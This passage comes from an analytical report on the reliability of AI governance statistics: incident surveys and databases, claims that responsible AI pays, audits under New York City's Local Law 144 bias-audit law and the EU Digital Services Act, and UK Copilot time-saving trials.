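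The 20-point rise has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the true change could be anywhere from near zero to near 40 points. The average number of incidents per organisation seems to have barely changed. It was 4.3 in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025, assuming each organisation had the middle number in its band and those in the top band had 12.

There is better evidence that organisations became less happy with their own responses to incidents. The share rating their response "good" or "excellent" fell from 67% (43 of 64) in 2024 to 42% (16 of 38) in 2025, a drop that is less likely to be due to chance. But McKinsey overstates the dissatisfaction by writing that almost 60% had "satisfactory or negative" views, since 12 of those 22 organisations had chosen "satisfactory".

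### Credit for incidents that did not happen

Only 8% of organisations in the 2025 survey reported an incident in the past year, but 25% credited their policies with a decrease in incidents. At least some of that 25% must therefore have reported none in the past year.

This could be honest, since an organisation that had three incidents two years ago and none last year has seen a decrease. Some respondents may also have counted near misses in one answer and only actual harm in the other, or meant that they would have had more incidents without their policies.

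A fall to zero incidents can't explain every answer, though. An organisation can only report a fall if it had incidents in the earlier year, and only 8% reported any in the 2024 survey. If the two samples are similar, at most about 8% could have seen a fall since then, or 11% if every organisation that answered "unknown" had also had an incident. The others that reported a fall would need to be comparing with an earlier period or using a looser definition, unless they just assumed their policies had worked, as some probably did.

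The trend in this figure also depends on which organisations are in the denominator. Stanford HAI first published the 2024 share as 22%, leaving out organisations that had no responsible AI policies. Its 2026 index included them, which lowered the 2024 share to 17%. The rise from 17% to 25% is therefore partly due to more organisations having policies, as the share without any fell from 24% to 11%. The table shows the effect of leaving them out in both years.

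| Benefit credited to policies | All respondents, 2024 to 2025 | Only those with policies, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer incidents | 17% to 25% | 22% to 28% |
| Better business operations | 32% to 36% | 42% to 40% |
| More customer trust | 26% to 30% | 34% to 34% |

Stanford HAI correctly reports that more organisations saw improvements in operations and customer trust, but organisations with policies were no more likely to report either benefit than a year earlier.

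### Three surveys with very different incident rates

The 8% figure looks low compared with the results of other surveys. The Stanford and Accenture survey covered 1,500 organisations in early 2025, each with revenue of at least $500 million. Adversarial attacks were the most common type of incident reported for the previous two years, at 56%, followed by privacy violations at 55%. Performance failures were the least common, at 46%. EY surveyed 975 executives, and 99% reported that their companies had lost money because of AI risks.

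The longer period explains little of the gap. Even if a different 8% of McKinsey's organisations had an incident each year, only 16% would have had one over two years. Differences in definition and in company size probably matter more. A failed adversarial attack that hurt no one would count under Accenture's question but not under the OECD's definition. The most common problems in EY's survey, breaches of AI regulations (57%) and damage to sustainability goals (55%), are also broader than most people's idea of an incident. A list of problems can also help respondents remember incidents.

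A company could therefore tell its board that 8%, 56% or 99% of its peers have had trouble with AI, and quote a survey accurately in each case. The board would also need to see the survey question to know what the figure meant.

### Claims that responsible AI pays

Consulting firms often argue that responsible AI is good for profits. The accountancy and consulting firm PwC (2025) surveyed 310 US business leaders over one week in the autumn of 2025. It reports that 58% "say that Responsible AI initiatives improve return on investment and organizational efficiency", and concludes that organisations are "realizing measurable returns". But according to the question printed under its chart, PwC asked respondents what they thought were the biggest benefits organisations "can gain" from responsible AI. The answers therefore measure expectations, since someone whose own company had gained nothing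 could truthfully tick "return on investment".

EY's survey found that companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees were far more likely to report gains in revenue, cost savings and employee satisfaction. On this basis, EY advises companies to move further along "the responsible AI journey" to increase the return on their AI investments.

That advice follows only if the monitoring and committees cause the gains. But a company whose AI products are making money has more to protect and more to spend, so it may set up an oversight committee because its revenue has grown. Company size could also explain both the oversight and the gains. McKinsey found that organisations investing $25 million or more in responsible AI were far more likely to report that AI had added more than 5% to their operating profit, and it called the investment a "key enabler" of value. But 41% of companies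 with at least $30 billion in revenue planned to spend that much, while most of those with under $1 billion planned to spend less than $5 million, so McKinsey is largely comparing very large companies with smaller ones.

Another problem is that the same person usually reports both the cause and the effect. Suppose 200 managers answer a survey, and monitoring has no effect on revenue. Half the managers are optimists who answer "yes" to 80% of questions about their company, and half are pessimists who answer "yes" to 40%.

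- Of the 120 managers who report monitoring, 80 also report higher revenue, which is 67%.
- Of the 80 who report no monitoring, 40 report higher revenue, which is 50%.

The survey would show a 17-point gap caused entirely by the managers' temperaments. A researcher could avoid this by taking revenue figures from audited accounts, and could deal with reverse causation by following the same companies before and after they introduced monitoring. EY's finding that eight in ten respondents report better productivity has a similar problem, since the time people think AI saves them can differ from the time it actually saves.

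All three firms also sell advice on AI, which gives them a reason to choose favourable questions and comparisons, though it doesn't mean that they invent results. EY asked about ten measures and highlighted two after it "dug deeper into the data". Ten measures compared with three business results make 30 comparisons. Even if there were no real links, about one or two of the 30 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

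Some of EY's evidence is stronger. Companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks had 4.5 of ten correct controls in place on average, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less. Larger companies would tend to have both more controls and larger losses, so company size should produce the opposite pattern. Controls may well prevent losses, and it would be surprising if catching costly mistakes never saved money. But a company can't use these surveys to forecast what it will earn from a monitoring system, and it has good reasons to prevent harm even when that costs money.

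### Two public counts

Some outside groups count AI incidents, mainly using news reports. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and human editors check each submission. It recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Stanford HAI uses the database as its main source because the records are reliable and stable, but warns that it is skewed towards English-language media and highly visible cases.

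The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (where harm happened), hazards (where harm plausibly could have happened) and unrelated stories. Another model checks whether each new event matches an existing one. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

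*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. It also describes how the two databases can count the same story differently. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for four days, so later coverage may become a separate event, whereas the AI Incident Database sometimes treats a run of related events as one.

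The Grok scandal shows how much this could matter. An update in late December 2025 allowed xAI's chatbot to make sexualised images of real women and children. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate of 6,700 images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. The coverage may have helped make January 2026 the monitor's record month. A database could reasonably count the scandal as one incident, or as several if each government's action started a new round of news. Neither count would show much about how many people the images hurt.

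Even one database's figures may not be comparable over time. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) used data from the OECD monitor up to October 2024 and found more than 500 cases a month by late 2023, with a peak of 844 in early 2024. Those figures included hazards. The OECD changed its method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques with language models, and has been re-sorting its older cases to match. The 844 is therefore not comparable with the 435 of January 2026, and the gap between them doesn't show that harm from AI almost halved.

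### What a rising count can mean

The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use AI, how often it causes harm, and how often someone reports the harm:

reported incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms reported

The AI Incident Database's count was 1.55 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. The table gives four ways this could have happened. Each number is the change from the year before.

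| Explanation | Uses of AI | Harms per use | Share reported | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI became more dangerous | 1.0 | 1.55 | 1.0 | 1.55 |
| People used AI more | 1.55 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.55 |
| Journalists covered it more | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.55 | 1.0 |
| AI became safer, but use doubled | 2.0 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 1.55 |

The rise probably has more than one cause. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that it partly reflects more media scrutiny. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the OECD monitor, reports that incidents have stayed a stable share of all the AI-related events the monitor detects, so stories about AI harm have grown at about the same pace as other stories about AI. This is evidence against AI becoming rapidly more dangerous, but it is weak because the number of news stories is a poor measure of how often people use AI. Harms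 per use could have fallen if use grew faster than news coverage, and the share could rise without any extra harm if journalists lost interest in ordinary AI stories.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that without a great deal of information about where AI is used, incident reports will probably lead people to believe that AI is becoming more dangerous when it is only becoming more common. The warning is fair, but wider use can still harm more people. A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire needs the total number of harms, while someone deciding whether a particular tool is safe needs the number of harms per use.

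*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, uses the same counts under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm". Growth did accelerate in absolute terms, with the yearly count rising by 84 in 2024 and by 129 in 2025, but percentage growth was steady, at about 56% and then 55%. The paper also argues that the counts are severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet. That is very likely true, and Atherton also describes the reports as a fraction of the harm people experience. But an undercount distorts the growth rate only if the share of incidents reported changes. If journalists report 5% of incidents every year, the growth rate is correct, but if they go from 5% to 8%, the count grows by 60% with no change in harm. Measuring that share takes evidence other than news reports.

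Breaking the counts down by type helps but has its own problems. Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and colleagues used a language model to classify the database's incidents, but their tool still needs full validation. Using their classifications, Booth reports that cases of malicious use, especially scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's cases into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while its cases increase. For example, if discrimination stories go from 20 out of 200 to 30 out of 400, their share drops from 10% to 7.5%.

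Fewer reports of discrimination could mean fairer systems, but discrimination is also the kind of harm that news reports are most likely to miss. Someone whose face appears in a deepfake video usually finds out and may complain publicly, but a qualified applicant rejected by a retailer's hiring tool gets the same email as every other rejected applicant and has no way to know there is anything to report.

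## Bias audits and compliance rates under outside inspection

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to expose hidden discrimination of this kind. Since July 2023, it has banned employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias. Academics, civil rights researchers and state auditors have inspected the results. Their work gives unusually good evidence of how much a reader can learn from an audit count or a compliance rate (the share of checked firms that meet a rule).

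### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and explains it in a guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in the city that the tool will assess them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

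New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each judges for itself whether the law covers its use.

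The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios (each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's) by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

If a tool gives scores and doesn't select anyone, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

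American regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many workplace discrimination laws, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies once it has posted the audit and notified candidates, though it may well be breaking other laws against discrimination. A high compliance rate under Local Law 144 would therefore be an activity measure, showing that employers had done the audits but not how fair their tools were.

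### Searching 391 employers' websites

Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find these documents in *Null Compliance* (2024). They trained 155 Cornell University students and assigned them 391 employers to search in October and November 2023. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer to look through its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked everything the students had recorded.

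| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Accounts of this study give different numbers of audits because they cover different sets of employers. Consumer Reports, which emailed employers for the study, gives 14 audits among 267 employers in its summary, *New Research*, while the paper's abstract gives 18 among 391. A third figure, 13, counts only distinct reports, because some employers posted the same report as their tool's vendor. The 267 is the better base because it leaves out employers with no jobs in the city, which had less reason to post an audit.

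Even the count of 18 is probably too low for these employers. Students clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer looking for an audit, and only 31% of the documents they took for audit reports really were. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers, 26 replied, and two supplied audit reports that the students had missed. The sample was also mostly firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

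Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a breach. They list seven possible reasons why an outsider might find no document, and only some of them would be violations. They therefore reject the conclusion that 95% of employers were breaking the law.

| Why a searcher finds nothing | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
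| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit legal risk | Yes |
| It sends its notice to candidates by email or post | No, as far as the notice goes |
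| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the place must be clear and conspicuous |

The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 employers the law covers. The 14 audits would be a rate of 70% if it covers 20 employers and 7% if it covers 200. Nobody outside the firms knows which is closer, and the firms have a reason to understate how many are covered. Of the 26 that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

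A low audit count could be a sign of success. One company replied that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City because of the law, though it used them elsewhere. If every employer with a biased tool did the same, the law would have worked and fewer audits would be published.

### Why a firm might post only a good audit

The audits that Wright and colleagues found looked reassuring. They contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, or about 2%. (The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which would mean about 15 low ratios, so one of its figures is probably slightly off.)

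In interviews for a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, possibly most, have ratios below 0.8 for some group. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then decided not to post the audit. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories and later took it down. They could not find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

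The law gives firms a reason to behave like this. A published ratio of 0.6 breaks no rule in Local Law 144, but it is evidence that a rejected applicant or the EEOC could use in a discrimination case. Keeping the audit private breaks the local law, for which Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year. That assumes one violation a day, and the law doesn't specify whether a violation is a tool, an applicant or a job advert. An employer might reason as follows, with invented numbers:

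- If it posts the bad audit, it has a 2% chance of a lawsuit costing $5 million, for an expected cost of $100,000.
- If it hides the audit, it has a 1% chance of a $500,000 fine, for an expected cost of $5,000.

The cost of a lawsuit is uncertain. Wright and colleagues cite, among other cases, the EEOC's settlement with a tutoring company over software that rejected older applicants. The company paid $365,000, less than the maximum local fine. The low chance of getting caught probably matters more. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the city under the law at the time of their study.

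If firms do withhold bad audits, the published ones will overstate how fair the tools are. Suppose 100 employers each have an audit, and 60 of the audits are bad because they contain a ratio below 0.8. The employers publish 12 of the 40 good audits and three of the 60 bad ones. A researcher who collects the published audits will find that 12 out of 15, or 80%, are good, when the true share is 40%. Microsoft's case studies have a similar selection effect.

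### What 116 published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger set. The team, which included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job, in 44 reports that 31 organisations had posted online. These findings could be used to present the law as a success, by quoting the 116 audits, or as a failure, because the team found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies.

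Some of the 116 audits also appear to share results. Reports on the interview software HireVue, posted by the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington, appear to include results from the same analysis. This may be legal, because the law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. But one result posted by four employers is much weaker evidence than four separate results, and either would add four to a count of audits. Pooling also means that an employer can post an audit containing little or none of its own data. If it sets a much higher cut-off score than the other employers in the pool, the published ratio may be a poor guide to what happens to its applicants.

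Gerchick and colleagues found many more low impact ratios than Wright and colleagues had, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in their set. The gap is smaller than it looks because the two studies counted different things.

| What the researchers counted | Share with a ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Single impact ratios (Wright and colleagues) | 2% |
| Sets of results for one way of grouping applicants, such as by race (Gerchick and colleagues) | 23% had at least one |
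| Whole audits (Gerchick and colleagues) | 53% had at least one |

The 13 reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below the 0.8 threshold, about half of all reports would contain at least one ratio below it. This is only a rough check, because real ratios aren't independent and the two sets of audits differ. But it shows how a vendor could truthfully advertise that 98% of its ratios are above the threshold even when half the audits contain at least one that is below it.

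The 53% is also evidence against the strongest version of the withholding explanation, since many employers do post audits with low ratios. They may judge that a low ratio for one small group carries little legal risk. All the low ratios came from results by race or by race and sex combined, where the groups are smaller than in comparisons of men with women and chance matters more. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group had less than four-fifths of the rate of a white group, and the other 59% showed fewer clear patterns.

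Auditors didn't always calculate the ratio in the same way. The law defines it as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should be above 1, yet 54% of audits contained at least one ratio above 1. In one audit, the auditor seems to have chosen the comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of applicants. Suppose a small group has a selection rate of 60%, a large group 50% and a third group 45%. The third group's ratio is 0.75 when compared with the small group, as the law requires, but 0.9 when compared with the large group. Leaving out the small group might be statistically sensible, but it moves the third group from below the four-fifths (0.8) line to above it.

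Some audits contained no information about the tool's effect on real people. Auditors may use test data if there isn't enough data from actual use. Test data was used in 16% of the reports and historical data in 75%, and the researchers couldn't tell which was used in the other 9%. In some cases the auditor created the applicants' scores with a random-number function. About half of any large group will then score above the median, so every impact ratio will be close to 1. A tool that marked down every woman would get the same result, because the audit didn't use the tool's own scores.

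Required information was often missing too. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find this date in 86% of audits. They found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year. Here too, a missing audit might mean that the employer had broken the law or that it had stopped using the tool. Some employers and auditors also replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare them to see whether the tool had improved.

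Some vendors and auditors made confident claims despite these gaps. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently left out the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "passed" verdict on various standards, even in audits where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed anything. A 100% pass rate could mean that all the tools were good, that the standards were easy, or that clients didn't publish the failures.

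### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants don't have to give their race or sex, and many don't. In 83% of the audits, the auditor reported that this information was missing for some applicants. The auditor leaves these applicants out of the impact ratio and reports how many there were. Several audits left out far more people than they included.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. For each group, they assumed that everyone of unknown race or sex belonged to that group, and then calculated its selection rate if the tool had rejected all of them and if it had selected all of them:

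lowest rate = selected / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (selected + unknown applicants) / (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, so B's impact ratio is 0.8. Another 100 applicants didn't state their group. If all of them were in B and the tool rejected every one, B's selection rate would be 40 out of 200, or 20%, and its impact ratio would be 0.4. If the tool selected every one, B's rate would be 140 out of 200, or 70%. Under the law's definition, B would then be the comparison group and A's ratio would be about 0.71. The published 0.8 is therefore compatible with severe discrimination against B, no discrimination, or discrimination against A.

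In the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. This figure assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Under that assumption, half the missing applicants in the example would be in B, and B's ratio could lie anywhere from about 0.53 to 1.2.

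The 70% and 28% figures are the shares of ratios that could be below 0.8 if the tool had rejected everyone with missing demographic data who was assumed to belong to that group, which is unlikely. Neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate. Gerchick and colleagues featured the 70% figure because it needed the fewest assumptions and was the easiest to explain. They also doubted the 28% figure, because research on how employers collect demographic data suggests that people who leave the question blank differ from those who answer it.

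Auditors could narrow the range with little extra work, because they can usually see whether the tool selected the applicants of unknown group. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report these applicants' selection rate. If the tool had selected 45 of the 100, putting them all in B would give a single ratio of 0.85. This wouldn't rule out discrimination, because B's ratio would be 0.39 if the 55 rejected applicants were all from B and the 45 selected ones were all from A.

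### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The city's department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. According to DLA Piper, the audit concluded that enforcement was "ineffective" overall.

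A compliance rate of 97% (31 of 32 companies) is a reasonable reading of the first number, but a rate of 47% (15 of 32) assumes that each of the 17 problems belonged to a different company. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe them as 17 potential violations of the law's requirements on audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. DLA Piper also counts them as "issues", so one company could have had several. If the 17 were spread over five companies, 84% of the companies would have had no problem. The total doesn't show how many companies were involved, and "at least" means that the true number of problems could be higher.

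Timko and Schmidt have a commercial interest in bias audits because they write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells them. DCI produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, including those with the repeated results. However, Timko and Schmidt's account of the numbers agrees with DLA Piper's, and a firm that sells audits gains nothing obvious from a higher or lower count of problems.

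Part of the gap between one and 17 comes from how the department checked. It didn't use its formal workbook for these reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, though it could have done both. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Inspectors without this expertise can report a high compliance rate without being dishonest, because they count a case as compliant when they don't recognise the problem.

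The sample would have limited even a perfect inspection, because the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had published of employers with posted audits. A firm that used a biased tool and posted nothing could not be on those lists. The department's 97% therefore covers only firms that had already shown some willingness to comply, and it probably overstates compliance among all firms the law covers.

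The department mostly relied on complaints to find the others. Mayuga told the Council that it had not received a significant number of them and would continue its "education-first approach". The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 information line about hiring tools. The line misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. If real complaints were misrouted at the same rate, only one in four phone complaints would reach the department, and those would come only from applicants who had realised that a tool had rejected them and that the law gave them grounds to complain.

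The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which was weak reassurance given how it had looked. It still agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to route complaints correctly, train staff, write down its procedures, monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

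The 77% adoption rate gives every recommendation equal weight, though some matter more than others. According to Timko and Schmidt, the city declined to research why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations, although it might look at some. These steps would have produced a trustworthy compliance rate. Without them, it's still unclear how many of the 17 were real breaches.

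Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over the department in 2026 with a larger budget. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) reports an authorised staff of 561, the highest in the department's history, with 409 in post. It lists many enforcement actions, including $5 million from three delivery apps and a $1.5 million settlement with fast-food franchisees, but none that Levine attributes to Local Law 144. In November the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

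If the department starts finding dozens of violations a year, the recorded compliance rate will fall. As with the firm that registers its missing AI systems, the drop would probably reflect better checking. To find out whether employers' behaviour had changed, the department would have to check a random sample of employers in the same way each year.

The city also describes its own AI with activity counts. The Comptroller has separately audited how the city governs its agencies' AI tools, which the agencies report themselves. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) quotes a city spokesperson's reply that the latest annual report had "a record number of algorithmic tools documented". The record could mean that agencies are reporting more fully or using more tools, and it doesn't show whether any of the tools work well.

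### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, has stricter audit rules. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo an independent audit every year. The audit covers their duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising, recommendation systems and risks to the public.

The European Commission decides which services are large enough for the audit rule to apply and publishes the list. This avoids the main obstacle that New York faces in measuring compliance, because the number of covered services is public and a service can't quietly decide that the rule doesn't apply to it. If 24 of 25 listed services published an audit, anyone could work out that 96% had met the duty to publish and name the one that hadn't.

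The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as employers do in New York. The Act tries to limit this conflict of interest. An auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Even with these rules, auditors still want to be hired again the next year. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India found that changing how auditors were assigned, paid and checked made their reports more truthful.

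Unlike in a New York bias audit, the auditor of a platform must reach a conclusion on each duty and then give an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the Commission's detailed rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion must explain why. If the opinion is anything other than positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to set out how it will follow them or justify not doing so. The platform must later publish the audit report and its response, though it can remove confidential information.

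Under these rules, one audit can produce several very different headline figures. For example, an auditor might check 40 duties and find 36 positive, two positive with comments and two negative.

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Duties with a positive conclusion | 90% |
| Duties the platform met, including those with comments | 95% |
| Overall opinion | Negative |

The platform would probably quote the 95% and its critics the overall opinion. Neither is false, but both leave out which duties the platform failed. A platform that fails only its duty to reduce serious risks to children has a much bigger problem than one that fails only its duty to publish a contact address for users, though both would score 39 out of 40.

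Industry-wide figures have the same weakness. If 20 platforms each failed one minor duty, the share with a positive overall opinion would be 0%, even though they met nearly all their duties. If auditors recorded the same failures as comments the following year, every platform would be "positive with comments" without having changed anything. A rise in positive verdicts might therefore reflect better platforms or more lenient auditors.

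Auditors have the most discretion when a duty is vague. The Act requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content in a "timely" way but sets no single deadline for all cases. A platform tells its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor can comment on them. If one platform aims to answer within a day and does so 80% of the time, while another aims for a week and always succeeds, the slower platform could get the better audit conclusion. A reader would need the actual response times to compare the two.

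The published documents are more useful for following one platform over time. If an auditor finds that a third of a platform's adverts are missing from its advertising archive, the platform has to respond in writing, and the next audit should show how many are still missing. A reader can compare the two figures without relying on any verdict, as long as both auditors counted the adverts in the same way.

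## Time savings: staff estimates against timed experiments

An auditor can count the adverts missing from a platform's archive. It is harder to count the minutes that AI saves, because the saving is the difference between how long a task took and how long it would have taken without AI:

time saved = time without AI − time with AI

Nobody has a record of how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. The person who did the task can guess, or a researcher can measure it by timing people on similar tasks with and without AI. The two methods often give different answers.

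Some organisations report the hours they saved by automating governance work, such as reviews and documentation. Others report the hours AI saved their staff in general, and present them as evidence that they adopted AI well.

### Hours saved on governance work

A change like Microsoft's simplified review process, in which an automatic system sends a product team its requirements, could produce the first type of figure. Suppose a firm carries out 2,500 reviews a year, and automation cuts the average review from six hours to two. The firm can report that it saved 10,000 hours. If both averages come from timesheets, this is probably about right, though it leaves out the time product teams spend filling in the new form.

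The firm would save the same 10,000 hours if its reviewers stopped asking difficult questions. To rule this out, it could put 50 products through both the old and the new review and compare the faults each found. Without such a test, the saved hours show only that reviews became faster. The saving is still useful if the reviewers spend the time on riskier products.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

The second type of figure is much more prominent in Britain, where the government has published several trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot. In the largest civil service trial, 20,000 people in 12 organisations had licences from the end of September to the end of December 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 working days a year.

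In a survey towards the end of the Copilot trial, 7,115 users estimated how much time the tool saved them on an average day, but nobody timed their work. They chose from bands ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts counted each answer as the midpoint of its band, except for the top band, which they counted as 60 minutes.

None of the bands was for people who lost time. Suppose eight out of ten users save 20 minutes a day, and the other two lose 40 minutes each correcting what Copilot writes. The true average saving is 8 minutes. But the two who lost time can only choose the lowest band, so even if the analysts count that band as zero, the average comes out at 16. The 60-minute cap would understate the savings of anyone who saved more than an hour, but probably few did.

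The people who answered also used Copilot more than other licence holders. Only 2% of them had not used it at all, while Microsoft's usage data showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The two measures aren't identical, but if a fifth of all licence holders saved nothing and the others saved as much as the survey's users, the average saving falls from 26 minutes to about 21. If everyone who skipped the survey saved nothing, it falls to 9.

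The Government Digital Service acknowledges that the savings are self-reported and advises readers to consider them alongside other research. But it writes in its key findings that participants "saved" 26 minutes, and in its conclusion that users "reported" saving them. In a written statement to UK Parliament (2025), a minister described the methodology as "robust". Microsoft, which sells Copilot, more accurately called the trial a "user perception study".

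### Diaries and timed tasks

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, evaluated its own 1,000 licences more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department analysed 300 diaries in which staff recorded each task they did with Copilot over a week, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot.

The analysts also asked staff whether they had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task without it. If staff threw the output away or did the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted the time as a loss. With these corrections, the average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images became a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3. Weighted by how often staff recorded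 each task, the corrections remove more than half of the hours that staff thought they had saved. Counting the extra tasks as a loss may be too harsh, since some of them may have been worth doing.

The department then watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Another analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without | Average saving in the diaries |
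|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 | 48 min |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 | 12 min |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 | None |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 | 36 min |

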